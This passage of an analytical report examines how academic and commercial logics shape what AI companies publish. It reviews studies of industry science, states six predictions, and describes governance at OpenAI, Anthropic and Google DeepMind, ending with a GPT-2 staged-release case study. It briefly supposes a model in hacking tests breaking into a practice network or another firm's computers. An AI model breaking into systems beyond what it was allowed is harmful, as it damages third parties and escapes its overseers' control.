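These theories would explain little about AI companies if scientists in industry and universities behaved alike. Sauermann and Stephan compared the two groups using a 2003 survey for the US National Science Foundation. Their sample was 5,018 PhD researchers in the life and physical sciences, 36 per cent of them in industry. Some differences were very large. Seventy per cent of the academics mainly did basic research, compared with 6 per cent of the industrial scientists. Half of the industrial scientists had applied for a patent in the previous five years, compared with 16 per cent of the academics.

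Publishing differed less between industry and academia than the theory suggests. Over the same five years, 62 per cent of the industrial scientists had published at least one article, against 92 per cent of the academics. Part of the gap arose because more of the industrial scientists did development work, which seldom leads to papers. Sauermann and Stephan estimated how much otherwise identical scientists would publish in each sector if they all did applied research. The difference in their chance of publishing anything was no longer statistically significant, although the industrial scientists still published fewer papers.

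They concluded that describing the sectors as having two conflicting logics exaggerates the difference between them and overlooks variety within each. In industry, for example, 71 per cent of life scientists had published, compared with 54 per cent of physical scientists. They still kept the idea. Differences in patenting, pay and freedom persisted among people doing the same type of work, which suggests that the sectors' goals and values matter as well as their tasks.

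The survey is a limited guide to AI companies. It counted papers but did not record their content, so a scientist who published one harmless paper and withheld ten others would count as someone who publishes. It also covered only one point in time, so it cannot show what happens when an employer changes its rules.

Perkmann and colleagues studied how people manage the two logics day to day at eight centres where three European universities did research with companies. They conducted 76 interviews with academics, managers and industrial partners, mostly between 2010 and 2012. Academics commonly had to clear papers with the companies before submitting them to a journal. Some companies asked for a delay so they could apply for patents or keep a temporary technical lead, and one professor recalled requests to "leave out a few details". But the sponsor of a project on storing carbon dioxide was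 happy for the academics to publish, because it wanted to learn from other researchers.

Much of the negotiation took place before there was anything to publish. Senior academics identified confidential topics in advance and avoided them. In one project they studied rock formations at the surface, because mining companies owned the underground data and the junior researchers badly needed papers. If sponsors rejected a project as too academic, the professors sometimes did it outside the centre. A list of papers a company blocked would therefore miss much of its influence. The same is probably true of AI companies, whose researchers can guess which projects will never lead to a paper.

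These precautions sometimes failed. One researcher left because confidentiality rules kept her from publishing on time, and another centre lost many junior staff who disliked doing industrial work. Perkmann and colleagues also found that the centres mixed the two logics, whereas earlier theory had assumed that such units belonged to only one.

AI companies reverse this arrangement. The academic logic dominated the universities, where the companies were guests. Professors had posts and projects in the wider university, so they could protect younger colleagues. The head of a research group inside an AI company usually has no such base and depends on the same executives who may want to stop the paper.

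Vogelgsang studied scientists in this weaker position. In late 2018 he spent about 200 hours observing a research department, including 33 meetings, at one of the world's ten largest drug companies, and held 11 formal interviews. The scientists designed clinical studies that had to satisfy leading academics, the company's managers and legal rules on matters such as patient safety. Any department on the approval committee could veto a study. Managers stopped a study of overweight patients because those patients need larger doses, which might have lowered the price per milligram.

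The scientists seldom challenged such demands openly. They designed each study by scientific standards first, then worked around the other departments, using tactics that Vogelgsang calls withdrawal, manipulation, collusion and ambushing. The chief scientific officer of the national branch spoke of sometimes using civil disobedience. Vogelgsang deliberately reports only the scientists' view, and managers might describe events differently. He studied which research went ahead, so it is a guess that scientists would use the same tactics to get a paper published.

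*Managing Ambiguities at the Edge of Knowledge* (2017), the only study here about AI researchers, also concerns the choice of what to research. It compares two university AI laboratories. The one that raised money through commercialisation was adventurous, but its research programme was thin and erratic. The one that relied on federal science agencies produced more consistent work with a narrow outlook, so public funding did not simply free researchers to follow their curiosity.

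"Commercial logic" may be too broad a term. *Institutional logics in the open science practices of university–industry research collaboration* (Lattu and Cai, 2023) identified six logics in two Finnish cases. A market logic hindered open publishing and data sharing, while a corporation logic supported them. Business reasons can therefore favour openness as well as secrecy, so a company that publishes has not necessarily put science before business.

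### Six predictions

None of these authors wrote about dangerous-capability research at AI companies. The six predictions below are a new extension of their work to this topic, so a prediction might fail because the extension is wrong, even if the theory is right. The rival explanation is that companies simply seek profit and publish whenever they expect to gain.

1. *As competition grows, companies publish less of what rivals can copy, whatever its danger.* When a company comes to depend on sales, the commercial logic becomes more central, and managers begin to judge papers by their use to competitors. They would withhold a harmless way to train models more cheaply, yet might still publish an alarming result that no rival could turn into a product. The prediction fails if a company goes on publishing methods that are easy to copy after strong rivals appear, or if it withholds only the dangerous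 ones. Profit-seeking predicts the same pattern, and the finding by Arora and colleagues that firms do less research when rivals use it already supports the simpler account. The two explanations differ mainly over speed. A company that cared only about profit would tighten its rules as soon as a rival became a threat, whereas habit and the loyalties of its scientists should slow a hybrid down.

2. *Companies give safety as their reason for withholding mainly where commercial reasons agree.* Meyer and Rowan observed that organisations explain themselves in terms that outsiders accept. Protecting the public is a more acceptable reason for secrecy than protecting a lead over competitors, especially for a company with a safety mission. The evidence against this would be a company that repeatedly gave up substantial revenue to keep something dangerous out of circulation. Profit-seeking implies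 a stricter version with no exceptions, so even one costly act of restraint would count against it. Restraint can also be good publicity, and someone determined to find a commercial motive could always point to that. Cost should therefore mean sales or investment that the company visibly lost.

3. *Hybrids give different units or kinds of research different rules.* This follows from the idea of structural hybrids and from selective coupling. A company that applied one rule to all its research, in the same way for every team, would contradict it. So would a company whose official categories made no difference to what came out. Profit-seeking also produces different rules wherever some research is more useful to rivals, as training methods are likely to be. The institutional account gains support only if the rules differ between teams whose results are about equally valuable to competitors,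 perhaps because one team consists of former academics. Judging by the eight university centres, the division will be untidy, with some commercial checks even on the most academic team.

4. *Policy and practice diverge where outsiders cannot check.* Anyone can see whether a company published a system card on the day it released a model. Nobody outside can see whether a review committee read a paper carefully. If Meyer and Rowan are right, companies keep promises of the visible kind more reliably. Internal documents or testimony from former staff would count against the prediction if they showed strict compliance with rules that no outsider could observe. Profit-seeking predicts the same gap wherever compliance is expensive. Where it is cheap, a company has no financial reason to break its own rule, but staff may still ignore a procedure they consider pointless. Haste and poor management cause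 gaps too, so a gap alone does not prove that anyone meant the policy for show.

5. *Researchers with academic norms resist or leave when a company restricts publication.* The researcher who left her university centre and the evasive drug scientists both point this way. The prediction fails if a company tightens its rules and its most academic staff neither object nor leave more often than their colleagues. Profit-seeking concerns companies and predicts little about employees, but a researcher who cared only about a career would also resent losing credit for a discovery. Better evidence would come from people with nothing to gain, such as senior scientists who object to restrictions on other people's papers. The test is harder because researchers choose their employers. Among scientists who had graduated within the previous three years, Sauermann and Stephan found that 74 per cent of those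 in universities considered independence very important, against 60 per cent of those in industry. A company may thus have few strongly academic staff to upset, and if the most academic ones leave after a first restriction, a second may pass quietly.

6. *Disclosure grows when outsiders would find out anyway.* A company loses more legitimacy if a journalist or a victim reveals a problem than if it reports the problem itself. When a model breaks into another firm's computers, that firm may notice, but a failure inside the company's own test network may have no outside witnesses. Silence about events that outsiders were almost certain to discover would count against the prediction, as would an equal readiness to report events that nobody else could have known about. Profit-seeking predicts the same behaviour, since there is little value in a secret that cannot last. A sincere safety mission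 does not: if other developers could learn from a failure, it deserves a report whether or not anyone saw it. Unfortunately, outsiders cannot calculate what share of hidden events companies disclose, since they do not know the total.

### Whether logics can explain any outcome

Institutional logics can explain any publication decision after the fact, so no decision could contradict the theory. An analyst can attribute a decision to publish to the academic logic, and a decision to withhold to the commercial logic or, if the result was dangerous, to the safety mission.

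The literature gives some support to this charge. *Speaking for Human Being* describes two versions of the theory, one from Friedland and Alford and one from Thornton and her colleagues, which share a core but remain distinct, so a defender has some room to choose the version that fits. Sauermann and Stephan suggest that their survey results could be read as the net effect of several logics, and so as a sign of how strong each one is. That reasoning is circular if the outcome is the only measure of a logic's strength, because the same outcome cannot also be evidence that the logic caused it.

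Researchers can avoid circular reasoning by measuring a company's logics before they look at its publication decision. They can find out who must approve a paper, what earns staff a promotion, where the money comes from and whom the company hires. If scientists control approval and papers lead to promotion, the theory predicts openness, and a secretive company with those features counts against it. Sauermann and Stephan used a similar approach when they compared people doing the same type of work in different sectors. If the sectors differed only because their tasks did, the gap in patenting should have disappeared. It did not, which supports the claim that goals and values matter.

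Profit-seeking is just as easy to fit to past decisions, and sometimes both explanations are true. The scientists in Vogelgsang's study believed that only sound research would persuade leading doctors to favour the company's drugs, so their academic standards also helped its sales.

Where both accounts predict the same thing, profit-seeking is the better default explanation because it needs fewer assumptions. Greater secrecy under competition and greater openness about events that would come out anyway are therefore weak evidence for institutional logics, even if they match predictions 1 and 6 exactly. The evidence would be stronger if a company let one team publish results that were as useful to rivals as those it forbade another team to publish, or if well-paid researchers resigned over restrictions that did not affect their own work.

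## How AI companies are organised and who approves publication

One sign of which logic prevails in a company is who can overrule its managers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ greatly on this. The publicly known powers mostly concern model releases, and there is very little public information about who approves papers.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that meant to make its findings public and royalty-free. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* describes how its structure has changed since then. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and capped Microsoft's return at 100 times its initial investment. Investors supplied $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional company. It did so in October 2025, after reaching an agreement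 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose with shareholders' interests. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of the business.

The foundation can overrule management despite its minority stake, because it appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can also demand safeguards or stop a model's release, but that power does not explicitly cover research papers. The company's board, like any board, could presumably order management to publish or withhold a paper, but nobody has to bring papers to it.

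The foundation's independence is also doubtful. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics, so they would be checking their own decisions. The agreement with California required the foundation to add one director from outside the company's board within a year. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

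In November 2026, California's attorney general sued both OpenAI's foundation and the company, alleging among other things that OpenAI had made misleading statements about the safety of its testing. No court has ruled on the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A lawsuit like this comes too late to change a publication decision, though it may make a company's lawyers more cautious about the next one.

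### Anthropic

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely. It is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The founders and a trust keep control away from the new shareholders. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that, in the final arrangement, the seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1 per cent of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another that elects four of the seven directors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use the joint share, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, cannot direct it alone.

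The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and has to work through the directors it elects. If the trustees objected to a paper, they would have to persuade or replace those directors, who would then have to instruct management, a slow process if the paper were due out the following week. The trustees can address the public directly in the commentary that closes Anthropic's annual *Public Benefit Report* (2026).

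The trust's control may also be conditional. The blogger thezvi concluded from a close reading of the share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees get special votes for this, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, identifies its members as the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The report also says an exemption from Nasdaq rules lets Anthropic put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations. None of the reported powers of the trust, the founders or the safety and risk committee refers to research papers.

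### Google DeepMind

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own AI group, Google Brain, in 2023. The merged group is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control most of the votes through shares with extra voting rights. DeepMind sought more independence for years, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had failed.

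Alphabet owns DeepMind with no trust or foundation in between. Alphabet's executives are the superiors of DeepMind's managers, so they can overrule them on anything, including whether to publish a paper. Of the companies discussed here, DeepMind has the simplest structure and therefore the clearest authority over publication. That authority rests with people who are responsible for Alphabet's profits.

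### From the finding to the paper

Suppose the model in one of these companies' hacking tests broke into the practice network. The research team would write up the result and show it to a manager. At Google DeepMind, under rules reported in 2025, the researchers would also have to convince several colleagues that it should be published. The approval process at OpenAI and Anthropic is unknown.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) details a related procedure, which would apply if the model got in through an unknown flaw in another firm's software. OpenAI first confirms that the flaw is real. A security engineer who did not discover it then reviews the report, and a programme manager keeps the records and deals with the software's maker. OpenAI tells the maker privately and usually publishes only with the maker's consent, though it reserves the right to inform others without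 it. The policy does not cover the model's skill at finding flaws, so a paper about that skill would need some other approval.

The safety and security review, such as Google's check for possible abuse, comes next. OpenAI reorganised its safety staff in July 2026 and, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, placed them under a vice-president responsible for both research and safety. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, said this would give them an earlier say in how OpenAI builds and launches models. They may hear about dangerous results sooner, but they now report to someone who is also responsible for the research they review. It is unclear which teams remain. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

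None of the three companies is known to have explained what its lawyers and communications staff may change or block. This matters because a commercial objection could easily be presented as a legal or communications concern.

The best evidence on who makes the executive decision is the companies' frontier safety frameworks, their published policies for handling dangerous models. The frameworks cover who decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but not who approves a paper. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a group of safety staff gives advice, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's policy, as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and a designated safety officer made the decision. Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, internal councils made it.

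The companies promise some disclosure in their frameworks. OpenAI undertook to publish, with each major release, what it had tested, the results for each type of risk and its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic promised to publish key information without sensitive details. Google DeepMind said only that it would aim to inform governments if a model posed a serious risk to the public that the company had not managed to reduce. A finding about a model that never goes on sale could fall outside the first two promises. OpenAI also allowed itself to redact results to protect safety or intellectual property, so readers may not know which reason applies to a given redaction.

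AI companies may tell governments about a model's capabilities before releasing it. In June 2026 OpenAI showed American officials what GPT-5.6 could do, then limited the launch to vetted partners at the officials' request, as CNA's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6* reports. A presidential order that month had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it.

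The table shows what is known about each internal step.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and manager | Known only for flaws in other firms' software (OpenAI) | Unknown | Several colleagues must agree, according to press reports |
| Safety and security review | Staff report to the head of research and safety (Yeniçağ); role in papers unknown | Unknown | Exists, according to Google in 2019; details unknown |
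| Legal and communications review | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Executive decision | Known for models (2025 framework), unknown for papers | Known for models (2025 policy), unknown for papers | Known for models (2025 framework), unknown for papers |
| Advance notice | Software makers (OpenAI); US government, for GPT-5.6 (CNA) | US government, for models that need stronger safeguards (2025 policy) | Governments, in cases of serious public risk (2025 framework) |

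OpenAI has stated clearer rules for outsiders than for its own scientists. In November 2026 it gave four research organisations access to some of its internal models and data to assess its safety work. One of them, Apollo Research, published its terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

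Under these terms, a restriction leaves a public trace, much as Navaie proposed. The terms' value depends on what the assessors can see. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who complain that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

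### How strongly the logics conflict in each company

Besharov and Smith call an organisation "contested" when several central logics conflict, and "estranged" when the logics conflict but one clearly dominates.

Anthropic looks contested, mainly between its safety mission and its business. Its charter and trust make the mission central, and its financial commitments make the business central too. The Tech Portal puts its purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, with almost $70 billion due within a year. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so Anthropic has to keep selling to meet them. Its prospectus describes safety and capability as "mutually reinforcing", which would make conflict rare, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company's warning to investors that decisions may conflict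 with its financial interests.

OpenAI is harder to classify. Open science was central to it in 2015 and now appears marginal. In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that they look at AI development through "commercial, national, and human" lenses. The essay praises AI's contribution to science but does not include science among the lenses. OpenAI therefore seems estranged when a scientist wants to publish and there is a commercial objection, since no formal body represents the scientist. It remains contested between safety and commerce because the foundation still has legal control.

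Control over publication is probably contested at Google DeepMind as well. It depends on published research for its reputation and hiring, while its parent needs products that rivals cannot copy. It is also the clearest hybrid of the three, a laboratory with academic habits inside a much larger business.

All three placements are tentative because they are based on formal control and money. Outsiders know much less about who approves papers or whether publishing them leads to promotion.

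### The argument that safety missions erode

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's will not stop a drift towards profit. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about companies with many small shareholders. In their theory, a bidder who plans to raise profits by polluting can offer a high price for such a company. A shareholder who dislikes pollution may still sell, because one vote hardly affects the outcome. Directors who fear such a bid will start polluting before one is made.

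OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards against shareholders. The chapter argues that this left the boards exposed to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own valuable stakes and whose departure could cripple the company. Its main example is November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and had promised them all jobs. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The employees had a lot of money at stake. A share sale completed three months later valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

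The chapter can only speculate, as it acknowledges, about the staff's motives. They may have trusted Altman, or resented a dismissal that the board barely explained. The chapter also dealt with private companies, and Anthropic has since gone public. The founders' majority makes a hostile takeover very difficult, which should weaken the pressure that Hart and Zingales described, but it gives control to superstakeholders. Each founder owns more than 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which reduces the personal motive, though a higher share price also benefits someone who wants to give more away.

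One remedy in the chapter is to make part of employees' shares depend on meeting safety goals, with a body like Anthropic's trust measuring the results. Two problems acknowledged in the chapter are that safety is hard to measure and that some harms would appear long after a typical three-year award had paid out.

Defenders can reply that a structure may change particular decisions even if it fails to stop a general drift. The law explicitly permits directors of a public benefit corporation to give up profit for safety, and Anthropic has warned investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for this reason. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei gave examples in October 2026, saying that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos for four months and had turned away firms under Chinese control.

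Both decisions probably cost Anthropic revenue, but the account comes from a chief executive defending his company, and it doesn't show that the trust or the legal form led to them. As the Harvard chapter notes, American courts already protect directors of ordinary companies who make careful decisions without a conflict of interest, so an ordinary company could have waited four months too. Two events at OpenAI are better evidence that structure matters, though neither concerned the publication of research. Its non-profit board dismissed a chief executive against the wishes of the largest investor, although the dismissal lasted only days, and the agreement with California put a safety researcher on the foundation's board.

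## GPT-2: a staged release at OpenAI in 2019

OpenAI was still a non-profit laboratory with no product on sale when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 was a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI published a paper about the model but held back the full version because it feared that people would use the model to do harm.

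One of OpenAI's samples, which Fortune (2019) reprinted, began with two human-written sentences about the theft of nuclear material from a train in Cincinnati. The model invented the railway line, a federal search for the thief and a statement from the energy secretary. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post announcing the model, listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social-media posts, and spam. It also admitted that the model sometimes described fires burning under water, and that only about half its samples were reasonable even on familiar topics.

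### What OpenAI released and when

GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured in parameters. In February OpenAI released the smallest, with code for generating text from it. It withheld the weights of the larger models, the training code and the training data. Readers had OpenAI's claim, much of the evidence for it and an outline of the method, but could not run the model that OpenAI was worried about.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published at the same time |
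|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report on the release, a template for sharing agreements |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | An updated report, a better detector |

OpenAI miscounted the parameters at first, so some accounts give the two smallest models as 117 and 345 million.

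OpenAI first described this as a staged release in May. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), treats the February decision as the first stage, which makes the process look more planned than it did in the original announcement.

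Before each release, OpenAI considered how easily people could use that size of model, how soon others might publish a copy, and how much demand there was for good uses. It also shared the larger models with four institutions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the generated text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied extremist propaganda, and the Universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and detection.

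The partners had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher and could not publish without written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers also co-authored OpenAI's report, so they were not fully independent judges of the release.

### What the partner studies found

In Cornell's first study, 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. Researchers had picked the best GPT-2 samples by hand, as a propagandist might. OpenAI's six-month follow-up post, *GPT-2* (2019), released the third GPT-2 model and described such results as a reason for more caution about releasing language models.

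The second Cornell study had no human editor. A program cleaned up 300 stories from each of three models. Each story continued the opening of the same article about a North Korean cargo ship. Two hundred people per model each rated one story for believability, accuracy and clarity, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. One reader noticed that a story described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but nobody said they suspected a machine had written the story they read.

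Readers found the largest model barely more convincing than the next largest, which was already in circulation, and the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model. That is a reasonable argument for the final release, but it depends on the earlier ones. A developer who reasoned this way could eventually release a very dangerous system if each version were only slightly more dangerous than the one before.

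Researchers at Middlebury retrained GPT-2 on the writings of white supremacists, jihadists, Marxist-Leninists and anarchists. Each version picked up its group's vocabulary and mostly kept to the group's views, though the white-supremacist version briefly argued for destroying Christianity. OpenAI published these results, which were direct evidence that the model could produce propaganda, and still released the model.

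### Detecting the text

OpenAI's first detector, released in May, used only the frequencies of words and pairs of words. It distinguished the smallest model's text from human writing 88 per cent of the time, but the full model's text only 74 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. OpenAI's final detector, built on a separate language model called RoBERTa, was about 95 per cent accurate.

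An accuracy of 95 per cent was still too low to rely on. Suppose one post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of both human and machine-written posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 human ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about nine in ten would be correct. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent accuracy.

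Attackers could also make detection harder by retraining the model. A detector that used the original GPT-2 scored 83 to 85 per cent, but only 76 per cent on text from a version retrained on Amazon reviews. Researchers at Middlebury found a similar drop with another laboratory's detector, but thought it was still useful because it hardly ever mislabelled human writing. If it flagged even 1 or 2 per cent of a network's posts, investigators would have good reason to suspect machine-generated text.

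### Looking for misuse

OpenAI monitored public forums and websites with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, and a few explicit plans, but no working code and no campaign. Those involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and they had lost interest by mid-May. OpenAI believed that press coverage of its announcement had prompted the discussion, so the warning about misuse may have led people to consider it.

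Monitoring forums can find amateurs, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that state-backed groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse the model, and that OpenAI could not devote much effort to tracking them. The researchers knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but they do not say for what purpose.

### Independent copies

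OpenAI had admitted in February that others could reproduce its work, and by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. Two attempts by students show that replication required few resources.

In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) described how, as an undergraduate in Munich, he had trained a model the same size as OpenAI's. Google lent him the computers for free under a research programme. Training took about a week, and the whole project took roughly 200 hours of his time and cost him €600 to €800. In June he announced that he would release the model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. After talking to OpenAI's staff and other researchers, he decided not to release it. He still stood by most of his argument, but wanted researchers to get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before something more dangerous appeared. In an *Addendum* on the model's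 quality, he conceded that releasing it would not have had the same impact as releasing the original, so withholding it was largely symbolic.

Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, worked with colleagues to replicate GPT-2. They released their 1.5-billion-parameter model in late August, more than two months before OpenAI released its own. *OpenGPT-2* reports that the replica performed similarly to the original on most of their tests and cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Neither student had worked on language models before. They tried several times to ask GPT-2's developers about details, without success. OpenAI complained that it could seldom find out how far other groups had got in replicating the model.

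Withholding the weights therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months. Withholding a model like GPT-2 would achieve even less today, because training one now costs about $73, according to a calculation quoted by the programmer Willison (2026).

### The criticisms and OpenAI's replies

The announcement annoyed many AI researchers. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also directed research at the chipmaker Nvidia, told The Verge that it put academics at a big disadvantage. Most of them could not afford to rebuild the model, she said, but a government running a propaganda campaign easily could. Miles Brundage, an OpenAI researcher, replied that the lab was well aware of the problem and was considering inviting more people to test the model.

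OpenAI later came close to agreeing with her about whom the restriction affected. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to matter mainly for people with little or moderate skill and resources. OpenAI had found from its monitoring that these people were less of an immediate threat than it had thought.

Delip Rao, an expert on text generation, thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. He argued that fake news is mostly text copied from other stories, so the people who produce it were not held back by the difficulty of writing fluent prose. Spam filters also check signals such as the sender's internet address, which better writing does not change. Cornell's studies measured whether readers believed the text, so they do not address this objection. Answering it would have required measuring how much time or money GPT-2 saved a propagandist who could already write, or copy, a believable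 story.

Brundage said OpenAI had consulted outside experts and had been warning about a broader class of systems as well as GPT-2, though he conceded it should have made the distinction clearer. He also pointed out that nobody can take back a released model. This is a good reason to wait when the danger is uncertain, but it applies to every model and does not help a developer decide when to release one.

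Some critics argued that releasing GPT-2 would protect people better than withholding it. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best tools for spotting their own output. OpenAI's experiments partly contradict this claim. RoBERTa, which cannot readily generate text, detected GPT-2's writing better than a GPT-2 model of equal size did. Researchers could train such a detector on the sample texts OpenAI had released in May, but they still needed the weights to study what a retrained version of GPT-2 could do.

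*GPT 2*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the model, quotes another critic who compared GPT-2 with Photoshop. The critic argued that Photoshop did little damage to society because everyone knows that people can fake photographs. OpenAI also wanted the public to become more sceptical, but hoped to give people time to adjust before the most capable version was freely available.

OpenAI found it harder to dispel the charge that it was seeking publicity. It had briefed reporters and let them try the system before the February announcement, which also invited readers to apply for jobs. Many headlines then presented GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. Rao blamed OpenAI for setting that narrative. Brundage said the laboratory had stressed the model's flaws and hoped that reporters would notice them. The label persisted, and in November The Next Web reported the full release under the headline *Remember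 that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

### The capped-profit company and prediction 2

OpenAI created its capped-profit company in March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, and its leaders were probably already planning it in February. The timing is a reason to suspect commercial motives, since a dramatic result would have helped attract investors and a laboratory that planned to earn money had a new reason to withhold its models.

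No known document connects the two decisions. OpenAI's posts about GPT-2 do not mention the new company, but OpenAI would have been unlikely to disclose a commercial motive if it had one. There is some evidence against a connection. Nearly a year earlier, OpenAI had written in its charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. It also released the full model for free after forming the company, which might have sold it, although the Brown version was already free to download.

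Prediction 2 is that companies cite safety mainly when they also have commercial reasons for the same decision. GPT-2 is a poor test because OpenAI had no sales to lose by withholding it. The announcement brought OpenAI attention and perhaps recruits, and the restriction did it little harm, as with the partial release in the earlier worked example. However, the partner agreements let OpenAI block papers only on safety grounds, a limit that a company trying to guard trade secrets would probably not have accepted.

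OpenAI's handling of the training data fits the prediction better. In February, OpenAI gave safety as its reason for withholding the data and training code, but its timeline of releases includes only part of the data and none of the training code. Once the full model was public, the data and code would have helped someone building a rival model more than a spammer. This is weak support for the prediction, because the Brown students had already assembled and published a similar dataset.

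### Prediction 5: resistance from researchers

Researchers objected loudly, and for the academic reasons that prediction 5 describes. But prediction 5 is about a company's own staff, and the best-known objectors worked outside OpenAI. Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, who led the work on GPT-2, signed both the February announcement and the later report.

The restriction did little harm to the GPT-2 researchers, who lost no credit because their paper came out on time under their names. Three of the announcement's seven authors, Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later left to help found Anthropic, but their reason was doubts about safety. The case therefore leaves prediction 5 largely untested.

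### What became practice, and what nobody could observe

OpenAI made staged release a respectable option. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator, Grover, in stages, and the software company Hugging Face held back some of its models. OpenAI also published its sharing agreement for others to adapt and contributed to Partnership on AI's work on publication norms. Models larger than GPT-2 were available by November, but OpenAI still completed the last stage to give other developers a full example to learn from. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the process did little good for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended it by saying that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to create them itself.

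Whether the delay prevented any harm is unknown. Outsiders could not misuse the full GPT-2 while OpenAI withheld it, and OpenAI found no serious misuse of the smaller versions. It could have found none because the model was never very dangerous, as Rao believed, because the delay gave people time to prepare, or because skilled attackers kept quiet. Comparing the months before and after November 2019 would not settle the question either, since a free copy had been available since August. Looking back on GPT-2 in 2024, Clark warned that it is difficult to justify present policy with imagined future risks, in remarks relayed by Willison (2024).

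## OpenAI's training details: withheld in 2023, partly published in 2026

In 2019 OpenAI published the size of each version of GPT-2, including the one it was withholding. It did not publish the size of GPT-4, which it announced on 14 March 2023. By then ChatGPT was a few months old, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and the company faced competition.

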